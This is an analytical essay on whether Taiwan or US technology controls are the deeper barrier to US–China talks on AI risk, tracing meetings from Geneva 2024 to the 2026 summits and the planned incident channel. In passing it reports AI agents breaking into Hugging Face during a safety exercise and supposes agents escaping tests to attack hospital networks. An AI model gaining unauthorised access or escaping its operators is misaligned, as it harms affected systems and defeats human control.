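# Is Taiwan or technology control the deeper barrier to US–China talks on AI risk?

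## The talks so far and what would count as a substantive agreement

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their governments have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023. Those dangers include AI systems that escape their operators' control, terrorists who use AI to design biological weapons or break into computer networks, and weapons that fire without a human decision. The talks have been rare and produced little. Officials held one meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not hold another AI discussion until September 2026. That month the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a direct line for warning each other about AI incidents.

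Neither government denies that AI is dangerous. When Chinese president Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he told Donald Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control and work together to prevent its misuse, according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). Trump is much more enthusiastic about the technology, but he too said in November that "we have to be careful", as the US government broadcaster VOA reported. Rivals who fear the same accident have a reason to cooperate even if they agree on little else, which is how Washington and Moscow came to sign arms treaties during the Cold War. Yet Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and the summit's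 results on AI take up only a few lines. The usual explanations for this start from two older disputes, over Taiwan and over American limits on China's access to technology.

### Taiwan, chips and unofficial talks

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people off China's south-east coast. The People's Republic of China has never ruled it but claims it as Chinese territory and reserves the right to take it by force. Since 1979 the United States has recognised the government in Beijing and kept only unofficial relations with Taipei. It "acknowledges" the Chinese claim without endorsing it. The Taiwan Relations Act, a US law also from 1979, makes it American policy to provide the island with defensive weapons. US administrations therefore approve an arms sale every few months or years and notify Congress. China regards these sales as interference in its internal affairs, so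 it protests and sometimes retaliates.

The second dispute is over the hardware that AI runs on. Companies train the largest AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best of them. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to sell China the most advanced of these chips and the machines for making them. The aim is to slow China's military and its AI industry. Washington has loosened some controls and now permits some sales under licence, such as Nvidia's H200 processor. It has tightened others, and a rule announced on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. "Technology controls" here means all these restrictions, as well as limits on access to frontier models, the most capable current AI systems.

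In official talks, people who hold government office speak for their governments and can commit them. Unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track II, are among scholars, former officials and company staff, who can try out ideas that a serving official could not voice but cannot commit a government. Some events fall in between, such as the "US-China Political Dialogue" held in Beijing on 12 November 2026. News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) lists American party representatives and businesspeople among those present, alongside Chinese officials and academics. The governments had promised their next exchange on AI for that same month, but this dialogue covered relations in general and was not part of the official AI talks.

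### From San Francisco to Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and the first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) relays the Chinese foreign ministry's own account of the meeting. Yang Tao, head of the ministry's department for North American and Oceanian affairs, chaired the session with Seth Center of the US State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council. China also sent staff from its science, industry and planning ministries and its internet regulator, and the US delegation included the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls.

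Each delegation described its view of AI risks and its domestic measures to address them, and Beijing objected to US restrictions on China's AI sector. Both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, and reaffirmed the presidents' San Francisco consensus, which was an agreement to talk. The readout mentions no further joint commitment and no date for a second session.

No second session followed, and the main result of the next two years was a one-sentence agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump returned to office two months later. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting then in preparation as the first US–China dialogue on AI under his administration, but gave no official reason for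 the pause. Neither government appears to have offered one publicly. Explanations that blame the gap on arms sales to Taiwan, chip controls or the change of president are therefore inferred from the timing.

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first such trip by a US president in nine years. He and Xi agreed to launch talks between their governments on AI, but the agreement was easy to miss. The American record of the visit is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which The Telegraph India covered in detail in *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's China visit highlights Iran deal*. The newspaper lists items from 200 Boeing aircraft to beef and poultry but none on AI, and it notes that the fact sheet does not mention Taiwan.

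The two governments also described the summit differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the readouts and concluded that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine, "strategic stability", which the two defined differently. An AI governance centre at Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, writing that the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. Both readings can be true, because the summit moved AI toward official talks without settling what the talks were for. By July, Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the September agenda, though only the first is about safety.

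### New York and the September texts

The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Xi's White House meeting with Trump. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles US trade. The official Chinese report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one line on AI at the end, after a paragraph on trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later China's commerce ministry called the talks the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The mechanism was then in its eighth round.

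Diplomats and security officials led the AI talks in Geneva, but trade negotiators led them in New York. AI now has a place in a channel that meets often and that both presidents care about, which the Geneva talks never had. But the people who discuss AI safety now also bargain over tariffs. That makes it easier for either side to make progress on one issue depend on the other's conduct on another, a practice called linkage.

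The US and Chinese governments published the summit's results in separate documents and issued no joint text. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's list of eight points came out the next day, and its English version is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passage on the AI dialogue and the incident channel is three sentences long in each document. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage.

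| | White House fact sheet | Chinese eight points |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| State of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
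| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Chairs, agencies, frequency | Not stated | Not stated |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

Outside their passages on AI, the two documents differ considerably. The American one, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints in large part, records that Trump argued for three-way nuclear arms control with Russia and China, while the Chinese list omits this. The AI passages match almost clause for clause, which suggests that officials settled the wording together. But they commit the two governments only to exchanging views and building a channel, and neither text requires a government or company to do anything to an AI system.

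The US and China use different names for the same talks, called the AI dialogue from here on. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry itself kept using "artificial intelligence". Two days later its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and repeated China's view that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

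The more important gap is in the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the other. Specialists who spoke to VOA that autumn differed on what those incidents might be. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had a more serious incident in mind, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI.

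The choice between Triolo's test and Chan's could determine whether one government has to notify the other of an incident. Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was intended as a safety exercise. If they had broken into a Chinese platform instead, Triolo's test would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's might not have, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage might have been small. The September texts do not specify which test applies. They also contain nothing about domestic reporting rules, without which a government might not learn of an incident in time to pass it on.

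The presidents' remarks also differed. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". On Saturday, the day the Chinese text came out, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, with a lead of at least a year, he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump's position is compatible with wanting a hotline, but harder to reconcile with sharing the details of how American laboratories test their models.

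### November: a speech and a summit

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the prepared text, which mentions AI along with the new boards for trade and investment. He said the two countries were setting up a channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents. He also went beyond the September texts by saying he expected the two sides to share their best methods of testing advanced models before companies release them, according to the passages quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

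In September the White House wrote that the countries "established" the dialogue, but six weeks later the official Chinese news agency reported Bessent as saying that they were "currently establishing" it (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). Washington expected the exchange of testing practice, but neither of the September texts mentions it.

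Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, talking for about an hour in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Washington had announced its rule on overseas data centres on 16 November, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Chinese readout called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention the chip dispute. The newspaper reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident channel, which is weaker than the wording of either September text.

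The most concrete result on AI from the meeting was an understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI, which Bessent described to CNBC. He said that people should "always be involved" when such a system makes a decision, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints his words next to the official Chinese version, in which Xi said that the countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese version does not mention armed forces. VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding Bessent described.

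So the understanding rests on one official's account of a private conversation. Bessent is a senior witness with no obvious reason to invent it, and Xi's published words are compatible with it. But that compatibility is weak evidence, because "human control" of AI in general has been a stock phrase of Chinese policy for years, and the Chinese readout mentions no new rule. The American version is also vague. Someone who approves every target a machine suggests, at one every few seconds, is "involved", and nobody has said which military actions are "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who agreed with the principle, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The 2024 nuclear pledge was much narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

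It is unclear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported Bessent's earlier statement that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, and the presidents did discuss AI there. But the summit reports in The Straits Times and VOA mention no separate session of AI officials, and neither government appears to have announced one by late November. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, which is how The Korea Times interpreted the White House wording in September. The date may also have slipped, or officials may have met without publicity. There is some reason to doubt that they met quietly, because when the Board of Trade, another body the presidents created in 2026, held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November, China's commerce ministry announced it within the week.

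Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

### Four levels of agreement

These talks have produced little. To be more precise about how little, we can sort agreements on AI risk into four levels by how much they require of each government.

At level 1, the governments hold regular meetings, such as a session like Geneva's every six months, with named chairs and a date for the next one. These meetings take up a few officials' time.

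Level 2 covers declarations and incident notification. The 2024 nuclear pledge is a declaration. A notification would be Washington calling Beijing to say that an American AI agent has escaped a test and is attacking hospital computers in Shanghai, and that the US government did not send it. At this level, each side has to make a public statement it can later be held to, or admit a failure it might prefer to hide.

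Level 3 is shared practice in testing and reporting. For example, both governments could require their companies to run the same test before releasing a model, to check whether it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The governments would then exchange the results. Such an agreement would affect how AI laboratories work and require each country to tell a rival something about what its best systems can do.

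Level 4 is verified limits on the development or use of AI. Verification lets each party check that the other is keeping the agreement instead of relying on its promise. For example, the two countries could cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a single model, and check compliance with inspectors or monitoring devices in data centres. The closest precedents are the nuclear treaties that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites.

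| Result | Level | Where it stood in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva meeting, May 2024 | 1 | Held once, never repeated |
| Pledge on human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | 2 | Published by both governments |
| Agreement to launch AI talks, May 2026 | 1 | Led to the New York discussion |
| AI discussion in New York, 20 September 2026 | 1 | Held, inside trade talks |
| AI dialogue, 25–26 September 2026 | 1 | Agreed; no separate session announced |
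| Incident channel, 25–26 September 2026 | 2 | Agreed; scope undefined, no sign that it is working |
| Exchange of testing practice, 10 November 2026 | 3 | An American expectation |
| Human control of military AI, 19 November 2026 | 2 | Oral, and described by one side |

So far, the two governments have reached level 1 in practice and level 2 mostly on paper or, in Bessent's case, in remarks on television. Level 3 has come up in a speech, and level 4 has not come up. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. If he is right, the limit of what the two countries can agree on is somewhere within level 2.

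Level 3 is the most useful threshold for a substantive agreement because it is the first level at which an agreement changes how anyone builds or releases AI before something goes wrong. This threshold arguably undervalues the incident channel, since a phone call that stops one government from mistaking a runaway program for an act of war might matter more than any number of shared tests. A channel that both sides had used for a serious incident would therefore deserve to count as substantive, but a channel that still lacks a definition of "incident" does not.

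### Three senses of "deeper"

People who call Taiwan or technology controls the deeper barrier often mean different things by it, and the claims need different evidence.

A dispute can be a barrier to meeting, which means that officials stop talking when it flares up. This sense is the easiest to check because meetings have dates. The dispute is a barrier to meeting if a government cancels or suspends talks soon after an arms sale or a new export rule, especially if it gives that as the reason. If the talks go ahead anyway, the dispute was not a barrier to meeting on that occasion. For example, Trump and Xi still met three days after the chip rule of 16 November 2026.

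The dispute can instead be a barrier to substance, limiting what officials can agree on even though they may meet often and cordially. Evidence of this kind of barrier comes from what negotiators ask for and fail to get, and from the subjects that the texts avoid, rather than from meeting schedules. The barrier can also block one level of agreement but not another. For example, a government might be willing to exchange phone numbers with a rival but refuse to show it the results of a safety test.

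The third sense is the hardest to establish. An underlying cause is a condition that produces other barriers and would still block agreement if they were removed. If Washington lifted every chip control and Beijing then accepted verified limits on AI, the controls would have been the underlying cause. If both governments still refused because each feared that the other would cheat or pull ahead, the controls would have been the product of some other cause. The same test applies to a settlement over Taiwan. Nobody can run either test, so the closest evidence is what the two governments did in periods when one dispute eased and the other did not.

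Different senses of "deeper barrier" can apply to different disputes. One dispute might be the most likely to stop the talks while another does more to limit the substance of the agreements, and neither has to be the underlying cause.

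## Taiwan as the barrier

Taiwan may be the deeper barrier to talks on AI risk because Chinese officials rank it above every other issue in relations with the United States and have repeatedly pulled out of talks on unrelated subjects to punish American support for the island. If they do the same with AI talks, the next large arms sale to Taiwan will end them. On 30 April 2026 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told US Secretary of State Marco Rubio by phone that Taiwan was the "biggest risk" in the relationship, according to The Star's *Ahead of Trump-Xi summit, Beijing puts Taiwan front and centre*. Two weeks later, in Beijing, Xi told Trump that Taiwan was "the most important issue" between them. He said that if they mishandled it, the two countries "could collide or even come into conflict", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Xi's 'blunt' warning to Trump on Taiwan exposes profound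 risks, say analysts* (2026).

Wang also asked Washington to honour its commitments and so "open up new space" for cooperation. Han Shen Lin, who runs the China business of the consultancy The Asia Group, read this as a conditional offer in which "compliance on Taiwan is presented as unlocking broader bilateral progress", The Star reported. But neither Wang nor Lin mentioned AI talks, so the claim that Taiwan holds those talks back is inferred from how Beijing has treated other subjects.

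### From an arms sale to a cancelled meeting

The process begins with a public American act, such as a visit by a senior politician or an arms sale. For a sale, the administration puts together a package and clears it informally with Congress before sending the formal notification that makes it public. China's foreign ministry protests, usually within a day. Most of the time Beijing stops there, or adds sanctions on the American manufacturers, which sell few weapons to China anyway. After acts it considers grave, it also calls off talks with Washington and blames the United States.

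Calling off talks appeals to Beijing because its alternatives are worse. It cannot stop the sale. Tariffs or limits on rare earth exports would invite American retaliation and hurt Chinese companies, and large military exercises risk a collision. Beijing loses little by skipping a meeting if Washington wants it more than Beijing does. This was true of talks on nuclear weapons, because China has far fewer warheads than the United States and sees little to gain from discussing them. Beijing can also resume talks in a day and count that as a concession. In November 2023 Biden presented the return of military talks, which China had broken off 15 months earlier, as one of the main results of his summit with Xi.

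If this account is right, Beijing can be expected to suspend official talks soon after a shock over Taiwan, even when nothing has changed on chips. It would name Taiwan as the reason, since a punishment works better when the other side knows what it is for. The talks would resume when Washington showed restraint towards the island.

### The eight channels of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, arrived in Taipei on 2 August 2022. She was the most senior American politician to visit in 25 years. Three days later, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) listed eight channels China was closing and gave her visit as the reason.

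The ministry cancelled a conversation between the two countries' regional military commanders, the defence policy talks, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where officers discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drug control, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases, and the return of illegal immigrants. Climate change has nothing to do with Taiwan, so the suspension of the climate talks is the best evidence that Beijing will give up talks on a shared danger to make a point about the island.

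The channels reopened at different speeds. Biden and Xi agreed in Bali in November 2022 to resume climate talks, about three months after they were cancelled. They did not agree to resume military talks and work on drugs until the San Francisco summit a year later. Defence officials met in January 2024 and the maritime group met that April, but the regional commanders did not speak until September 2024, more than two years after the cancellation.

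American restraint does not explain this timetable. The Biden administration announced a $1.1 billion arms package for Taiwan in September 2022 and sweeping chip controls in October, but Beijing still returned to the climate talks in November. More arms sales followed in 2023 before the military talks resumed. Each time, the channels reopened at a meeting between the two presidents. Beijing seems to have wanted those meetings to go well, and reopening channels was probably an easy way to help. The 2022 case therefore fits the Taiwan account's prediction about how talks stop, but not its prediction about how they resume.

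The ministry's list also left out trade and economic talks. Beijing closed channels that it thought mattered more to Washington and kept those that its own economy needed. In 2026 the two governments added AI to the trade channel, which may give AI talks some protection that climate talks did not have.

### Arms control and the nuclear pledge in 2024

China suspended talks with the US again two months after the Geneva meeting on AI. American and Chinese officials had held a rare round of consultations on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Washington wanted another. On 17 July 2024, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that continued US arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for these consultations, so China would "hold off discussion" of a new round. He said responsibility "fully lies with the US" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign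 Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

At the same briefing, a reporter asked Lin about American plans to press Japan and the Netherlands to sell China less chip technology. Lin accused Washington of "malicious attempts to block and suppress China's semiconductor industry", but he did not suspend any talks over the plans, as he had over arms sales to Taiwan. The two cases are not quite comparable, because the arms sales had already taken place and the chip measures were only under consideration.

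There is also reason to doubt that Taiwan was the real cause. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) described the decision as a halt to the talks, but Lin spoke only of a further round, and the question he was answering suggests that China was already avoiding one. The reporter, from a Chinese state news agency, said that American officials had complained for weeks that Beijing was declining to meet and had given no substantive response to their proposals. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, likewise treated Lin's statement as confirmation that China had rejected the American offer. If Beijing did not want to discuss its growing arsenal, the arms sales would have been a convenient excuse. Beijing would name Taiwan in either case, so its stated reason is weaker evidence than it looks.

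Beijing suspended arms control talks over Taiwan but did not extend the suspension to AI. Six weeks later, at the end of August 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, and the Chinese account of his talks listed a second round of the AI dialogue among the two sides' plans. That round never happened, but Beijing was still willing to say publicly that it would discuss AI.

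Biden and Xi then met in Lima on 16 November 2024, at that year's APEC summit, and made their pledge on human control of nuclear weapons. The pledge is hard to reconcile with the view that Taiwan is the deeper barrier. Beijing had refused further talks on nuclear weapons four months earlier, and Washington had approved nearly $2 billion in air defences for Taiwan only three weeks before the summit. At the same meeting Xi named Taiwan first among four "red lines" for Washington, so the dispute over Taiwan evidently did not stop him from agreeing on AI.

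Still, a one-sentence pledge between presidents requires much less of a government than regular meetings of its experts. Susan Thornton, a former head of East Asia policy at the State Department, calls the pledge a positive but "very incomplete start" in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University describes it as narrow "but nonetheless meaningful" and suggests the two countries bring in the other nuclear states. The pledge did not restart the arms control consultations, where officials might have worked out what "human control" means for an early-warning system or a submarine. So Taiwan may be less of an obstacle to declarations at level 2 than to the regular meetings that would give them content.

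### The arms packages of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan worth $11.1 billion, which The Star describes as the largest package ever. Before the end of the month Beijing had sanctioned 20 American defence companies and held live-fire exercises around the island, but it published no list of suspended talks. If Beijing matched its response to the size of the shock, it should have closed more channels than it did over Pelosi's visit, though there was no AI dialogue for it to suspend.

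China reacted to the sale by halting discussions about a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Taiwan News. Trump had announced days before the sale that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, so Beijing broke off this contact just as Washington was easing one of its technology controls. This fits the Taiwan account well, but the damage was limited to defence contacts. The trade truce survived, and Trump still went to Beijing in May, about a month late because of the war with Iran.

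By then the dispute had moved to the next package, worth about $14 billion. It includes Patriot missiles, an air defence radar and an automated command system, according to NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*. Congress cleared it informally in January 2026, but the White House has not sent the formal notification, Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk write in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*. They count the delay as the fourth major disruption to arms sales in 21 years.

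American officials have given different reasons for the delay. In February, Taipei Times (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that some in the administration feared that approving the arms sale would "derail" Trump's trip to Beijing. The Journal attributed the hold to pressure from Xi. After the trip, Trump called the arms sales a "negotiating chip", a remark that Chalfant (2026) reported in *Debatable* was poorly received in Congress. The acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, later told a Senate hearing that the Pentagon had paused the package because it needed the interceptors for the war with Iran. Taipei said that nobody had told it this, and the Takshashila Institution's *New Arms and A Leg To Stand On* points out that both statements may be technically true.

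Beijing's impression of Washington's motive matters more for predicting what Beijing will do than the motive itself. Glaser and Munk think China takes the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of arms sales, "if not a veto over them". Doshi warns in *Trump Shouldn't Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales* that the hold will embolden Beijing. If they are right, China has more reason to link other matters to Taiwan, because doing so appears to have worked.

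A week after the May summit, the Financial Times' *Pentagon official's Beijing visit in doubt over $14bn US arms package* reported that China had again held up a visit by Colby, signalling that it could not approve the trip until Trump decided on the weapons. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *Pentagon officials Beijing visit in doubt over 14 billion US arms package* (2026). If the report is accurate, this is the clearest case in 2026 of Beijing making a meeting conditional on Taiwan. Yet only days earlier, Xi had agreed to start government talks on AI, with no public condition about arms sales. Together, the two decisions suggest that Beijing handles talks differently depending on the subject, and that it treats AI separately from defence.

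The package's status has hardly changed since. In early June, Trump told reporters "We're looking at that", according to Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026). In August, Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026) reported that Republican congressman Michael McCaul expected the president to send it to Congress soon. It was on hold after the September summit, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). It was still on hold when the presidents met in Shenzhen, and Trump had not approved it by late November.

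### Taiwan at the three summits of 2026

The argument over Taiwan at the summits was largely about Beijing's demand that Washington say it "opposes" independence for the island. Washington has long said that it "does not support" independence, which means that it will not help Taiwan declare a separate state. Saying "opposes" would put the United States on record against one possible choice by Taiwan's voters, and China could cite the statement whenever Washington helped the island.

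| | Beijing, May | Washington, September | Shenzhen, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi on Taiwan | Mishandling it could lead to conflict | Trump should maintain a position of "opposing" independence | Washington should "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions |
| The American position | No mention in the White House readout | Trump did not adopt "oppose" | Trump "does not support" independence, according to the Chinese readout |
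| Result on AI | Agreement to launch talks | AI dialogue and incident channel agreed | Oral understanding on military AI, described by Bessent |
| The $14 billion package | On hold | On hold | On hold |

Trump came closest to Beijing's position in May, when he said after the summit that he was "not looking to have somebody go independent". In September, Xi urged him to "maintain the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence", as if Trump already held it. The German Marshall Fund reports that Trump "did not take the bait". IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* reports that Taiwan's foreign ministry criticised Beijing's account of that summit.

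In November the Chinese side reported the older American formula without complaint. The only source for Trump's words is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which places Xi's remark on Taiwan directly after his call for coordination on AI safety. Beijing has repeatedly demanded an end to arms sales, but the readout did not mention them, as Hindustan Times' *Xi warns US of major setbacks in ties* noted. Beijing may have seen no need to raise them. In the translation used in ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026), Xi said that Washington must "keep doing the right thing", which sounds like approval of the hold on arms sales. The official English version has no "keep", so this may be reading too much into one word.

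The events of 2026 are consistent with Taiwan being the deeper barrier, but they don't rule out technology control. Washington held back arms from Taiwan all year, and the two governments agreed on more about AI than they had in the two years before. Before the May summit, however, Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group observed in a piece for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy that Trump had paused new export controls as well as shows of support for Taiwan. Either pause could explain the calm. Hsiao prefers a third explanation, that both governments wanted a truce while they prepared for the next round of competition.

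In November, the presidents met in Shenzhen despite the new rule on overseas data centres, while the arms package for Taiwan was still on hold. The meeting briefly showed the effect of a technology dispute without a new arms sale. There has been no opposite case this year, with a big arms sale and no new chip rule, so nobody can say whether a sale would have done more damage.

### Taiwan and limits on military AI

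The argument so far has been about whether US and Chinese officials meet. For most AI risks, it is hard to see how Taiwan would limit what they could agree on once they had met. For example, a test of whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon works the same way regardless of who governs Taiwan.

Military AI is different because the Taiwan Strait is where American and Chinese forces are most likely to fight. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the region, described a plan to meet a Chinese invasion with thousands of drones in the strait, giving the rest of his forces time to arrive. China is also building large numbers of drones. Both sides expect the other to jam radio links, and a drone that has lost contact with its operator can either abort its mission or choose its own target. A strict rule that a person must approve every strike would therefore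 limit each side most in the war it is preparing for.

This may help explain why the November understanding on military AI is so vague, though that is a guess, because there is no public sign that negotiators discussed Taiwan in connection with it. To make the understanding precise, the two governments would have to decide whether it applies to a drone over the strait. Thornton reports that incidents involving unmanned vehicles are already becoming more frequent in the western Pacific, and she wants the governments to discuss such systems before a crisis. Taiwan could make it harder for them to agree on specific limits for military AI, as well as to meet at all.

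### Has Beijing ever suspended AI talks over Taiwan?

The main weakness of the Taiwan account is that there is no known case of Beijing cancelling an AI meeting because of Taiwan. Beijing has publicly cited Taiwan when breaking off military, climate and arms control talks, but it appears never to have done so with AI talks. Thornton blames the shortage of AI talks on "low trust and the sensitivity surrounding the AI competition", and does not list Taiwan among the causes.

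Beijing's silence is not conclusive, because a quiet decision in late 2024 to let the AI dialogue lapse over Taiwan would have left much the same public record. The Geneva meeting had no agreed successor, so Beijing had no meeting to cancel. Beijing can also refuse a meeting without announcing it. Lin gave his reason for avoiding arms control talks only when a reporter asked, after weeks of American complaints, and China's refusals to receive Colby became known through leaks. But in autumn 2024 Beijing was saying publicly that it planned a second round, and China's president agreed to the nuclear pledge, so Washington could hardly have noticed if China was withholding AI talks as punishment.

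A better defense of the Taiwan account is that the current dialogue has not yet faced a major arms sale. The two governments agreed to that dialogue eight months into the hold on the $14 billion package, and the hold is unlikely to last forever, since Taiwan has strong support from both parties in Congress. Glaser and Munk expect Beijing to grow angrier the longer the delay lasts, so that approval in 2027 would cause a worse reaction than it would have in January 2026. Hsiao also expects tension over Taiwan to rise before the 2028 elections.

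Whether Beijing would then suspend the AI dialogue depends on how much it wants the dialogue. Beijing loses little by breaking off talks that Washington wants. On AI, Beijing seems to want talks more than Washington does, since Xi called for cooperation in both September and November, while Trump said he wanted to leave AI where it was. Cancelling a meeting that Trump hardly values would do little to punish him. The dialogue is also part of the trade channel, which Beijing did not suspend in 2022. These are good reasons to think the AI dialogue is safer than the climate talks were.

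The incident channel is more exposed. Among the eight channels of 2022, it most resembles the maritime agreement, under which officers discuss how to keep an accident from becoming a fight. Beijing cancelled those meetings when high tension made such an accident more likely, and did not hold another for 20 months. It was apparently willing to treat crisis communication as something Washington had to earn. If it took the same attitude to AI incidents, it could suspend the channel in the weeks after an arms sale, when each military would be most likely to mistake a runaway AI agent in its networks for an attack.

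Even a temporary suspension could do lasting harm at level 3. The defence policy talks took 17 months to resume after Pelosi's visit. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so specialists who stopped comparing safety tests for 17 months would return to systems they had never examined together. A few such interruptions could keep the two countries from ever agreeing on a shared test, even though Taiwan has no bearing on what the test should contain.

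The coming arms sale will be the first real test of the claim. If Trump approves the full package and AI officials still meet as planned, Taiwan will look like a barrier mainly to military talks. If Beijing cancels their meeting and blames the sale, that will be the first direct evidence that Taiwan blocks talks on AI risk. The result may be less clear, however. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, told reporters in November that Washington might approve the weapons in smaller parcels, according to NDTV. Beijing could protest a small sale but continue the AI dialogue, which would not show how it would have responded to a large one.

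## Technology controls as the barrier

Washington is trying to slow China's AI industry while asking China to help make AI safer. People who consider technology controls the deeper barrier think Washington cannot do both. They argue that Beijing will not discuss limits on AI while the US is restricting China's AI industry, and that Washington will not lift its controls because it treats its lead in AI as a matter of national security. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council says in *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) that export controls upset Beijing "practically more than anything else right now other than maybe Taiwan".

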